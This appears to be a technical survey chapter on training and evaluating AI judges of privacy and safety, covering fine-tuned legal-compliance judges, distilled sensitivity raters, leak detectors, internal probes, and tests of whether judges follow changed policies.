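Here $s$ is a question drawn from the training cases $\mathcal{D}$, and $a$ is the whole answer, including the reasoning, that the model $\pi_\theta$ produces. The reward is always 0 or 1, so its average is the share of correct answers. If the model reaches the right verdict in 7 of 10 attempts at a case, its expected reward on that case is 0.7.

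The model can't adjust its weights to "be correct" directly, so the algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), works token by token. It compares each answer with how well the model was expected to do, and calls the difference the advantage, $\hat A_t$. It then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Tokens in better-than-expected answers become more likely and those in worse ones less likely. The clipping limits each change. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, for example, raising a helpful token's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 counts in full, but raising it further in the same update earns nothing.

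Software can easily compute this reward from the label. But it gives a missed violation the same score as a false alarm, and a verdict with sound reasoning the same score as one that cites the wrong article. It also trains the model to reproduce any mistakes in the labels.

### How large the tests are

Hu and colleagues used four fifths of the cases for training and the rest for testing. Li and colleagues report in *ContextLens* that the resulting test sets have 628 cases for the GDPR and 600 for the AI Act. Hu and colleagues' HIPAA scores are consistent with a test set of 43 cases. That leaves 5,080 cases for training if the collection has 214 HIPAA cases, not the 211 in the published table.

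Hu and colleagues also report 5,080 reasoning examples, one for every training case, although R1 got about 13 per cent of such questions wrong in their test and the checker should have rejected those answers. They may have asked R1 again until it gave the right verdict, or the figure may count cases before the check. If they asked repeatedly, the examples for the hardest cases could contain weak arguments that happened to reach the right verdict.

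### Where the gain comes from

The table converts the published percentages into correct verdicts. The average counts each law equally, as in the paper.

| Model | HIPAA (43 cases) | GDPR (628) | AI Act (600) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 553 | 283 | 70.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 35 | 548 | 423 | 79.7% |
| After supervised training | 37 | 576 | 506 | 87.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38 | 579 | 506 | 88.3% |

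Hu and colleagues report a 17.6-point improvement over Qwen2.5-7B. About half of that comes from OpenThinker's earlier training in mathematics and code. The legal training added 8.6 points.

Of the 254 correct verdicts the judge gained between the first row and the last, 223 were on the AI Act, where accuracy rose from 47.2 to 84.3 per cent. GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test stories for that law from the same online questionnaire, so a model can learn which questionnaire answers lead to which verdict, and how GPT-4o tends to describe them, without learning much about the law. The judge may have learned some law too, but this test can't separate these kinds of learning.

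A result from *ContextLens* supports the less favourable interpretation. On the same 600 cases, GPT-4o-mini answered the questionnaire's questions without any legal fine-tuning and reached 88.1 per cent, which was better than the fine-tuned judge.

The gain on the GDPR cases is smaller, from 88.1 to 92.2 per cent. A judge that called every case prohibited would score 76.1 per cent on these cases, and many of the permitted cases come from company policies, so they read differently from the prohibited ones. On HIPAA, which has the most realistic cases, the gain is only five cases out of 43.

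Hu and colleagues also report that the trained judge beat R1, its teacher, which averaged 86.5 per cent. R1's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of cases on these tests, so its score may come from different items. The trained judge is cheaper to run than R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It writes about 600 tokens per answer, while OpenThinker writes 1,424.

### What reinforcement learning added

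The final step raised the average by 0.9 points, with one more HIPAA case, three more GDPR cases and no more AI Act cases judged correctly. The HIPAA case accounts for most of the rise, because each of the 43 HIPAA cases moves the average by almost 0.8 points. Even at best, if the step corrected four errors and introduced none, the standard exact version of McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.125.

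Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment on six smaller or newer models. Reinforcement learning raised the average for four of the seven models, including the main one in the count, and lowered it for three. The best evidence for it is that Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got 43 more of the 600 AI Act cases right with reinforcement learning.

A model does learn from the reward when it hasn't already learned the same things by imitation. Qwen2.5-7B gained 20 points on the AI Act from reinforcement learning alone. Most of what a model can learn from the reward therefore seems to be available from R1's examples, which makes them a good starting point for a builder with a limited budget.

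Newer models also gain less from the full training procedure. Qwen3-8B averaged 85.9 per cent without legal training and 87.8 per cent after both steps. It judged 41 more GDPR cases and 8 more AI Act cases correctly, but one fewer HIPAA case. Qwen3-32B scored 86.3 per cent without legal training.

### Tests by other researchers

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DAIS*, tested the released *Context Reasoner* models on their own sample of GDPR and AI Act cases. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the project's public training data. These are their results:

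| Judge | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 89.0% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the *Context Reasoner* data | 91.2% | 38.2% |
| Released model, supervised training | 82.0% | 76.4% |
| Released model, reinforcement learning | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 84.8% | 67.8% |

The released models kept a large advantage on the AI Act. On the GDPR, they scored about 10 points lower than Hu and colleagues report, and below an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that the gain on the GDPR depends on test conditions, but it doesn't refute the original figures, because the prompt, the sample and the method of reading answers may all have differed.

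The second row is more puzzling. When Hu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on R1's examples, its accuracy on the AI Act rose from 41 to 83 per cent. When Wang and colleagues trained the same model on the public data, its accuracy rose only from 36 to 40 per cent. Different training settings could explain the gap, or the model may need to write out its reasoning at test time. The cause is still unknown, so builders can't count on the public data to reproduce the gain Hu and colleagues reported.

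Wang and colleagues use the teacher's reasoning differently. They split each explanation into two to five smaller questions, such as whether the law applies and which condition is missing. The model learns to answer each question given the earlier answers, and separately learns to give the verdict from the case alone. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 89.0 to 95.4 per cent on the GDPR and from 40.8 to 48.6 per cent on the AI Act. When they replaced the earlier answers with ones from mismatched steps, the AI Act score was 40.0 per cent, so the links between the steps seem to matter. But 48.6 per cent is a poor score on a test with three possible verdicts, and far below the scores of the released *Context Reasoner* models.

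*Safety Compliance* (2025) combines the two earlier methods. It generates cases from the clauses of the AI Act and the GDPR, much as *GoldCoin* does for HIPAA, and trains Qwen3-8B on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-V3.1. It then trains the model further with reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The test cases are also synthetic, so the results have the same weakness as the AI Act results above.

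Other projects train assistants to disclose less, which is a separate skill from judging. *It Takes Two* (2026), for example, trains a model towards two versions of itself, one that favours completing the task and one that favours withholding unnecessary information.

### Whether the training carries over

If fine-tuning taught general legal reasoning, the judge should also improve on tasks it never trained on. Hu and colleagues ran several such tests.

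| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | OpenThinker-7B | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench, 162 legal reasoning tasks | not reported | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | not reported | 68.4% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Questions on flow parameters | 72.2% | 60.7% | 71.8% | 75.3% |

The scores rise on every test, but some of the improvement is a recovery. OpenThinker's training in mathematics and code had lowered its score on the questions about flow parameters by more than 11 points, and the supervised legal training only brought it back to Qwen2.5-7B's level. The gains on LegalBench and MMLU might also be partly a recovery, but Hu and colleagues don't report the Qwen2.5-7B scores needed to check.

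Reinforcement learning looks more useful on the parameter questions than on the verdicts. It raised accuracy by 3.6 points, although the parameters weren't part of the reward. However, the questions aren't independent. Half of the 5,844 concern HIPAA, and if those HIPAA questions all come from the 43 test cases, there are about 68 questions per case.

The 2.9-point rise on LegalBench in the same step is hard to interpret because none of the four categories that Hu and colleagues list rose by more than 0.4 points. The increase must come from tasks outside those categories or from a mistake in the table.

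These tests give some reassurance that legal training didn't damage the model's other abilities. They don't show whether a judge trained on some privacy laws can apply another, which is the question a builder is most likely to have. Hu and colleagues trained on all three laws at once. Training on HIPAA and the GDPR and testing on the AI Act would check this directly and also remove the advantage of having seen the questionnaire.

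### Fine-tuning or retrieval

Li and colleagues argue in *Privacy Checklist* that retrieval without further training can match or beat fine-tuning. They tested this on the same 214 HIPAA cases, but their judges choose among three verdicts at once, while Fan and colleagues' judges decide applicability and compliance separately.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how the fine-tuned Llama-2 13B would do if it first decided whether HIPAA applies and then judged only the cases it considered covered. It would get all 107 inapplicable cases right and 81 or 82 of the others, for a total of 188 or 189. Llama-3 8B with rules retrieved by keyword search got 188 right. The two judges also found about the same number of violations, roughly half of the 20. On this evidence, they perform comparably, and neither can be called better.

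But even this comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the model. Llama-3 is newer and already got 166 cases right with a direct prompt. The same conversion puts the untrained Llama-2 13B between 158 and 176 correct cases. The fine-tuned judge may also have benefited from the difference in style between applicable and inapplicable cases, which an untrained judge could not have learned.

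Fine-tuning scored higher than retrieval on the European laws. Qwen2.5-7B with retrieval scored 82.4 per cent on the GDPR and 55.8 per cent on the AI Act, while the trained judge derived from it scored 92.2 and 84.3. But the retrieval scores cover the whole collection, and the fine-tuning scores cover only the fifth held out for testing. The trained judge had also received OpenThinker's general reasoning training. It could write up to 2,048 tokens per answer, compared with 512 for the retrieval judge, and its settings allowed up to five retries. Unreadable answers lowered the retrieval judge's scores considerably, so the difference in length alone could account for several points.

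When the law changes, a builder who relies on retrieval can replace the old clause with the new one the same day. A fine-tuned judge may go on applying the old clause until someone writes new cases and retrains it, though a bad search can't mislead it.

A fine-tuned judge can also receive retrieved rules, but neither *GoldCoin* nor *Context Reasoner* tests that combination. A clean experiment would test the same model with fine-tuning alone, retrieval alone, both and neither. All four versions would need the same prompt, answer length and unseen cases, including some cases from a law that the training left out.

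## Training a small model to replace a large judge

The fine-tuned judges described above have billions of parameters and write hundreds of tokens before each verdict, which may be too slow or expensive for checking every message in a busy system. A much smaller model that returns only a score can be fast and cheap enough, but it must first learn to score messages as a good large judge would.

Privacy is another reason to avoid a large judge, because asking an outside provider whether a message is too private to share requires sending the message to that provider. *aipsy-judge* (2026) describes a judge of chatbots' psychological safety that runs on the builder's own computer. It has 26 billion parameters, uses about 4 billion of them at a time and fits on a Mac with 48 GB of memory. No transcript leaves the machine, so nobody has to strip out names first and risk missing some.

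The simplest option is to prompt a small open model without training it. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of leaks between AI agents, reports a check on 200 labelled segments, half of which contained leaks. Qwen2.5-7B missed 7.4 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the clean segments, compared with 6.9 and 4.1 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Each difference is less than one segment. But small models do much worse at rating how private a text is.

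### What people and models make of the same texts

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation* is the main source of human privacy ratings for comparison with models' ratings. The study used 25 texts from each of ten collections, including tweets, company emails, product reviews and posts about mental health. In total, 677 people in 45 countries were asked to rate 20 texts each, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Thirteen models each rated all 250 texts five times on the same scale.

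The earlier figures for people's agreement with one another were 0.39 overall and 0.54 averaged over pairs. The second figure is unreliable because two people chosen at random had fewer than two texts in common on average, and alpha means very little on one or two texts.

People disagreed partly because they used different criteria. Some looked for names and places, while others considered the topic or how embarrassed the writer would be. One participant called a text harmless whenever the writer couldn't be identified, regardless of its topic. The models nearly always used the same two criteria, sensitivity and identifiability. The seven commercial models agreed with one another at an alpha of 0.84, compared with 0.13 for the two smallest open models.

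The researchers conclude that models tend to rate texts as more sensitive than people do, with an average of 2.6 against 2.4. Much of that difference comes from the small models. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 3.6, while six of the 13 models, including all three from OpenAI, averaged less than people did. On mental health blog posts, however, 12 of the 13 models averaged higher than people, who gave them 3.2. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average was the highest, at 4.5. A counselling service that used such a rater should expect too many high scores.

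Cost favours the models heavily. The researchers paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings and under $20 for 16,250 model ratings.

### Why a model can match the average so well

If three people rate a post 2, 3 and 4, a model that answers 3 agrees with their average but with only one of the three people. The same effect appears across the whole test, where Mistral Large 3 (675 billion parameters) had an alpha of 0.716 with the average human rating but only 0.502 with individuals, using the same ratings.

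A rough calculation gives the score an ordinary person would get against the average. Treat each person's rating as a shared view of the text plus a personal deviation. If two people agree at level $\rho$, then a share $\rho$ of the variation is common to everyone, and averaging $k$ people shrinks the personal part to $(1-\rho)/k$. If people use the scale in similar ways, one person's agreement with the average of $k$ others is about

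$$\alpha \approx \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho+(1-\rho)/k}.$$

Each text had about 55 raters, so $k$ is 54. The formula gives 0.56 if $\rho$ is 0.39 and 0.70 if $\rho$ is 0.54. A model that reaches 0.72 therefore does at least as well as a typical person, but most of its apparent lead over human agreement comes from averaging the raters' scores.

Matching people's average judgment is also little help to an assistant that serves one person. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine recent models could predict 1,000 real people's answers to questions about sharing data with AI systems. The models received each person's background, experience with AI and stated attitudes to privacy. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 25 per cent for random guessing. Larger models and more reasoning hardly helped. Stated attitudes were often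 not the best predictor, because people who say they worry about privacy may still share a great deal.

Agreement between models can also be misleading. In *User Perceptions vs. Proxy LLM Judges* (2025), 94 people and five models evaluated chatbot responses to 90 privacy-sensitive scenarios. The models agreed closely with one another, but each model's judgments correlated poorly with the people's. A small model trained on any of the five models' judgments would have learned to give consistent judgments that few of these users shared.

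### Copying the ratings into a small model

*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* reports how well a small model can learn a large one's ratings. The process, called distillation, has four steps:

1. The researchers took 20,000 texts from each of the same ten collections, leaving out the 250 that people had rated.
2. Mistral Large 3, the teacher, gave each text a rating from 1 to 5.
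3. The researchers trained an encoder with 150 million parameters, the student, to predict the teacher's rating. An encoder reads a text and assigns it to a class without writing anything.
4. They tested the student on texts it hadn't seen, first against the teacher's ratings and then against the average human ratings.

The student gave exactly the same rating as the teacher for 74.9 per cent of the unseen texts, compared with 45.9 per cent for always answering "harmless". Its F1 was 91.5 per cent on harmless texts and between 58 and 69 per cent on the other four levels. In the middle of the scale, most of the student's wrong ratings differed from the teacher's by one level.

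The student reached an alpha of 0.737 against the average human rating, slightly above its teacher's 0.716. The paper gives no confidence interval for either figure. If alpha is treated like an ordinary correlation, each figure has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.06 on 250 texts. Comparing the two models on the same texts is more precise, but even if their ratings correlate at 0.9, the margin on the difference is about 0.04, twice the observed gap, so the student may be no better than the teacher.

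Anyone with both sets of ratings could check this with a bootstrap, which means drawing 250 texts at random with replacement, recalculating both alphas, and repeating this thousands of times. If the teacher had the higher alpha in a good share of the draws, the student's lead could be luck.

The researchers suggest that training on so many ratings smooths out the teacher's random variation from one answer to the next, but they don't claim that the student is more correct. Averaging several of the teacher's ratings for each text would test this explanation. If it is right, the averaged ratings should do as well as the student's.

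A better argument for distillation is that the student lost little performance. An even smaller encoder, with 17 million parameters, reached 0.708, while Mistral 7B, which has about 400 times as many parameters but was not trained on the task, reached 0.563. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. However, the training and test texts come from the same ten collections, all in English, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the encoder would work on hospital notes or Korean emails.

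### A sensitivity rating leaves out the context

The student's only input is the text, so it would give Bob's operative report the same score whether Alice sent it to Bob, his doctor or his employer. Of the five flow parameters, the score reflects the type of information and, in part, whether a reader could identify the subject. It can't reflect the recipient or the transmission principle unless the text mentions them. The researchers acknowledge that their model rates texts largely in isolation, without the audience, purpose or setting.

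So the student isn't a judge of contextual privacy, but it could help one, for example by flagging texts for closer review. Low-scoring texts may also need review, though. "Back in town on Friday" is harmless in a message to friends but not in one to a stalker. A builder could try to distil contextual judgment by pairing each text with several recipients and purposes and having the teacher judge every combination.

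The score sometimes behaves oddly even as a measure of sensitivity. The researchers ran the student on 555 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which experts had marked up for anonymization. Masking everything the experts had marked lowered the average score from 3.25 to 1.39, as expected, but masking 30 per cent of the words at random raised it to 3.56. The researchers take this difference as a sign that the student responds to what is masked, not just to the presence of masks. But removing words can't add private information, so the student must be responding partly to something else, perhaps the broken text. It also rated a quarter of the original judgments as harmless, although they contained about three direct identifiers each on average.

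### Detecting people without their names

*Privacy Policy Enforcement Guardrails for Data-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zafar, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) compares small detectors with a prompted judge on a narrower task. The detector has to flag combinations of ordinary facts that can identify someone in answers a system gives from medical, financial or legal documents. Ordinary filters can remove names and account numbers from these answers, but a lawyer, for example, can still be identified by the combination of age, city, number of children and recent custody case.

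Real leaks are too rare and too sensitive to train on, so Zafar and colleagues used synthetic ones. Their safe examples came mainly from public sources such as question-and-answer sites. For the unsafe examples, language models wrote answers that included two to four identifying facts about a patient, client or legal matter.

Their detector converts each answer into 3,072 numbers using three embedding models. One statistical model learns where safe answers lie in that space, and another learns where unsafe answers lie. If $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_u$ measure how well an answer fits each group, its score is

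$$\delta = \sigma_u - \sigma_s.$$

The detector flags the answer if $\delta$ is above a chosen cutoff. If the answer fits neither group, the detector abstains and sends it to a person.

The design extends Trust the Typical, an earlier method that learns only from acceptable cases and rejects whatever looks unusual. That method can miss privacy violations, because an answer that leaks a patient's identity can look like normal medical writing.

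### The borderline test

The first version of the detector looked excellent on ordinary test data. Zafar and colleagues measured it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen leak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe answer. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

The safe answers were then replaced with 1,000 borderline ones per field, written to resemble the leaks in style but without the identifying facts. The borderline answers include anonymized case reports, quotations from public guidelines and statements about whole age groups.

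| AUROC | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, ordinary safe answers | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| First version, borderline safe answers | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.792 |
| Improved version, borderline safe answers | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.930 |

The first version of the small model had mostly learned to recognize the way professionals write about a patient or client. All the leaks were written in that style and few of the safe examples were, so the model could do well on the ordinary test by recognizing style alone.

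The improved version adds 4,000 borderline answers to the safe training examples and replaces the statistical model with a one-class support vector machine. Zafar and colleagues recommend both changes, but the new model may matter more. In medicine, it raised the AUROC by 0.18 on its own, and the two changes together raised it by 0.24.

The borderline test may be somewhat easy for the improved version. Different language models wrote the training and test answers, but both sets contain the same five kinds of text. Some kinds, such as advice addressed to "you", don't sound much like a story about a patient. In medicine, the improved version wrongly flagged 13.1 per cent of the anonymized case reports, compared with 4.5 per cent on average across the five kinds.

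Any judge trained on synthetic cases can learn to tell acceptable examples from unacceptable ones without learning the rule if the two groups come from different sources. The GDPR cases in *PrivaCI-Bench* carry this risk. A builder can reduce it by writing a safe version of each unsafe example, changing only the facts that make it unsafe, and holding some of the pairs out of training for testing.

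### Three detectors compared

Zafar and colleagues also tested a supervised classifier and a prompted judge. The classifier was a small neural network trained on the same embeddings with "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The judge was Qwen2.5-14B, prompted with a definition and six examples. The percentages below are shares of the borderline safe answers in each field.

| | Improved detector | Supervised classifier | Prompted judge |
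|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained, medicine | 10.7% | 85.0% | No option to abstain |
| Abstained, finance | 3.5% | 72.8% | No option to abstain |
| Abstained, law | 3.7% | 69.7% | No option to abstain |
| Wrongly flagged when deciding every case, medicine | 4.0% | 28.3% | 30.2% |
| Wrongly flagged when deciding every case, finance | 35.1% | 47.1% | 8.6% |
| Wrongly flagged when deciding every case, law | 4.3% | 26.2% | 5.4% |
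| Time per answer | about 5 milliseconds | about 5 milliseconds | about 1 second |
| Cost per answer | about $0.00001 | about $0.00001 | about $0.01 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that only their detector is fit for use. It is clearly faster and cheaper than the judge. The reported prices imply a thousandfold difference in cost, although the researchers describe it as ten thousandfold. The accuracy results are mixed, because the judge raised about a quarter as many false alarms as the detector in finance. Financial guidance for whole groups contains many incomes and dollar amounts, which the detector misclassifies as facts about one client.

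The detector raised few false alarms in medicine and law at that cutoff, but it caught only 80 per cent of the leaks in medicine and 72 per cent in law. With the cutoff set to catch 95 per cent of leaks, the detector wrongly flagged 23 per cent of the borderline answers it decided in medicine and 41 per cent in law. The comparison doesn't include the share of leaks the judge caught, so the judge's false alarm rates are hard to compare with the detector's.

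The two alternatives might do better with different settings. The classifier abstained on most borderline answers under one rule. For the test in which it had to decide, Zafar and colleagues report its false alarms only at a cutoff of one half. A higher cutoff would reduce them but miss some leaks. The judge, Qwen, is an open model, so a builder could choose a cutoff on the probability it assigns to "unsafe", as in one of the *CASE-Bench* methods. Zafar and colleagues call the judge impossible to calibrate, but they base this on the answers it returns, which take only a handful of distinct values.

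### Reading the judgment from inside a model

A developer who already runs a language model can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. Running the probe takes almost no extra computation because it reuses those numbers.

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios from templates. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist or with friends at a dinner party. The prompt ended just before the model's answer on whether the disclosure was acceptable, and the probe used the model's internal state at that point.

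| Method | Test cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | Template scenarios | 1.00 |
| Trained probe | ConfAIde | up to 0.84 |
| One main direction of variation | ConfAIde | 0.43 |
| Three main directions | ConfAIde | 0.77 |

ConfAIde is an existing benchmark of contextual privacy, so the 0.84 there is more useful than the perfect score on the templates, which could come from giveaway phrases such as "dinner party". The last two rows use directions found by comparing the scenarios in each pair. One direction did worse than chance and three did much better, which suggests that the models don't represent privacy as a single scale from acceptable to unacceptable.

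In another test, Wang and colleagues varied the recipient, the type of information or the transmission principle, with five options for each. The part of the models' internal state that best separated the five recipients identified them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on the other two parameters was close to the 20 per cent expected by chance. The parts that best separated the information types and the transmission principles showed the same pattern. The models therefore represent the three parameters separately, which a contextual judge needs. But the prompt states the recipient, so recovering it from the internal state doesn't show that the models know which recipients are appropriate.

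The same models leaked secrets in 24 to 39 per cent of the ConfAIde scenarios where they had to respond in a conversation. A model's behaviour is therefore a poor indicator of what a probe can recover from it. The study doesn't compare the probe with asking the same model for a verdict, so a builder would have to test both before choosing one.

Probes have worked well on other classification tasks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes outperformed prompted language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when the system used the probe's extreme scores and sent the 8 per cent of cases with scores in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

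A privacy system could divide the work in the same way. At the prices in the guardrail comparison, sending 8 per cent of answers to the large judge would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. Because the judge could correct only the answers it received, the builder would also need to check a sample of the answers the small model was confident about.

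## Testing whether the judge follows the context and policy it is given

Rules, past cases and facts about a user can improve a verdict only if the judge uses them, and a high score doesn't show that it does. Suppose a company writes its own policy for what its chatbot may discuss, and in 95 of 100 test cases the policy agrees with what the judge learned in training. A judge that ignores the policy can score 95 per cent. It fails only on the five cases where the company wants something unusual, and those are probably why the company wrote a policy.

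Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges with and without a written safety policy, and average accuracy changed by only about two percentage points. The policy covered familiar subjects such as hate, self-harm and misinformation, which the large AI companies define in similar ways. Several of those companies worked together on a shared list of 13 hazards for the MLCommons benchmarks. A test based on such a policy measures whether a judge's decisions match the common view of harm, but gives little evidence of whether the judge can apply a different one.

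### Counting changed verdicts

Alloula and colleagues propose two measures. Context sensitivity is how often a judge changes its verdict when the prompt also explains something about the case. Steerability is how often it changes its verdict when the policy changes. For a judge $j$ and $N$ cases,

$$\text{Sens}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i\oplus c_i\mid s)\neq f_j(x_i\mid s)\}, \qquad \text{Steer}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f_j(x_i\mid s')\neq f_j(x_i\mid s)\}.$$

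Here $f_j(x_i\mid s)$ is the judge's verdict on case $x_i$ under policy $s$, $c_i$ is the added explanation, and $s'$ is the altered policy. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two verdicts differ and 0 when they match.

Suppose a hospital's policy lets its assistant send test results to any doctor on staff, and the hospital then narrows the policy to doctors treating the patient. A judge assesses ten messages under each policy and gets all ten right under the old one.

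| Cases | Recipient | Verdict under the old policy | Correct verdict under the new policy | Judge's verdict under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Treating doctor | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 3 | Treating doctor | Permitted | Permitted | Prohibited |
| 4–5 | Another staff doctor | Permitted | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| 6–7 | Another staff doctor | Permitted | Prohibited | Permitted |
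| 8–10 | Patient's employer | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The judge changed its verdict on cases 3, 4 and 5 out of ten, so its steerability is 0.3. A perfect judge would have changed four verdicts and scored 0.4. Comparing these scores overstates how well the judge followed the new rule, because it made only two of the four required changes and one that was wrong. Its accuracy under the new policy is 70 per cent, against 60 per cent for a judge that ignored the change. Interpreting steerability therefore requires knowing both the judge's accuracy and how many verdicts should have changed.

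### Explaining unfamiliar words

The 13 judges came out between 2024 and March 2026. Ten are general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The other three, Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, were trained to classify unsafe content.

To test context sensitivity, people wrote 194 English prompts containing slang or events from after July 2024, near many of the models' training cutoffs. Each prompt came with a short explanation of the new term. A second set had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which required local knowledge.

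On the English prompts, the explanations raised the judges' F1 by 0.06 on average. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Alloula and colleagues describe the average gain as a 10 per cent increase, which implies that F1 rose from about 0.6 to only about 0.66. On the multilingual prompts, context brought no consistent gain, probably because most of the judges already knew the local terms.

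The judges changed their verdicts more often on prompts with rare words, which supports the idea that they rely on context mainly when they know little about the subject. But an unchanged verdict isn't a failure if it was already right. For example, none of the judges changed its verdict on a question about "learn Chinese", a sports slang phrase aimed at players who perform badly, but the question sounds harmless with or without an explanation of the slang.

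A high sensitivity score isn't necessarily good either. When Alloula and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that each prompt had one meant for another, average F1 hardly changed. But the judges that changed the most verdicts when given the right explanations also tended to change the most when given the wrong ones, and Nemotron changed the most in every experiment. The high sensitivity scores of such judges probably reflect some instability.

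### Changing what counts as unsafe

To test steerability, Alloula and colleagues altered the policy in two ways. One version made all self-harm content safe and all sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of a sensitive subject unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services. On the multilingual prompts, judges changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts on average, although the new policies required them to change more than 15 per cent. Accuracy was up to 15 points lower under the new policies.

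One explanation is that the judges couldn't follow unusual instructions at all. To test this, the researchers wrote an absurd policy in which only ball sports are unsafe, and had the judges apply it to 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and subjects such as photosynthesis. Most judges scored above 95 per cent, so they could follow an arbitrary rule. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse, even though they are built for safety classification. Their training may have fixed what they classify as unsafe too firmly for a prompt to change it.

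A harder version of the test applied the ball-sport policy to the multilingual prompts. None of these mentions sport, so the judge should label them all "safe", including the harmful ones. Most judges did, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya got 15 to 45 per cent wrong. This is a problem for anyone who needs the judge to apply a policy exactly as written, though a company might well want a judge that flags dangerous content even when the policy doesn't cover it.

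The word "unsafe" seems to cause part of the difficulty. When Alloula and colleagues asked for class 1 or class 2 instead of "unsafe" or "safe", and removed every mention of safety, steerability more than doubled. A builder can try this in minutes, but accuracy is worth checking as well as the number of changed answers. Across the two altered policies and five test conditions, balanced accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, by up to 10.6 points. In one it fell from 68.4 to 49.4 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

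The relabelled prompt also stated directly which content belongs in which class, whereas the safety version described low and high severity and left the judge to convert severity into a verdict. Some of the gain may come from the clearer instructions. Both versions told the judge not to explain its answer, so the results could also understate what a judge can do when it is allowed to reason.

Some judges were consistently more steerable than others, with GPT-5.2 among the most and Claude 4.5 Sonnet among the least. Steerability didn't correlate significantly with accuracy or context sensitivity, though 13 judges are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For now, a builder has to measure each of these properties separately.

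### When only the wording changes

A judge should change its verdict when a rule changes, but not when someone merely rewrites the same rule. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, test both, using records of agents' actions from R-Judge and ASSEBench. They set out three principles:

1. Rewriting a policy without changing its meaning should not change verdicts.
2. Making a policy more lenient should change verdicts, and nearly always from "unsafe" to "safe".
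3. Any remaining instability should occur mainly on cases that people also find ambiguous.

For the first principle, they altered sentence structure, swapped words for synonyms, or moved exceptions from the middle of the policy to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including its scope, its exceptions and how much risk it tolerates. Weng and colleagues also ran the identical prompt three times, because a judge may change its mind when nothing has changed. They subtract this background rate from the rate of changes after a rewrite:

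$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{jitter}}$$

The judges were four small, inexpensive models and one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol.

| Judge | Changes when rerun | Extra changes, all equivalent rewrites | Extra changes, exceptions moved | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
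| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Rewording the policy significantly affected Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini. Gemini's figure of 7.6 per cent excludes 153 comparisons in which its answer to the rewritten policy was unreadable. Counting each of those as a change would raise the figure to 26.6 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like one of the worst judges without the correction for reruns, but most of its changes would have happened on a rerun without any rewording.

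In Weng and colleagues' results, every judge changed at least three times as many verdicts when the policy became more lenient as it did, beyond the background rate, under any single equivalent rewrite. This doesn't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength. The judges can evidently tell the difference to some extent, though wording still affects too many verdicts for a close comparison between two agents.

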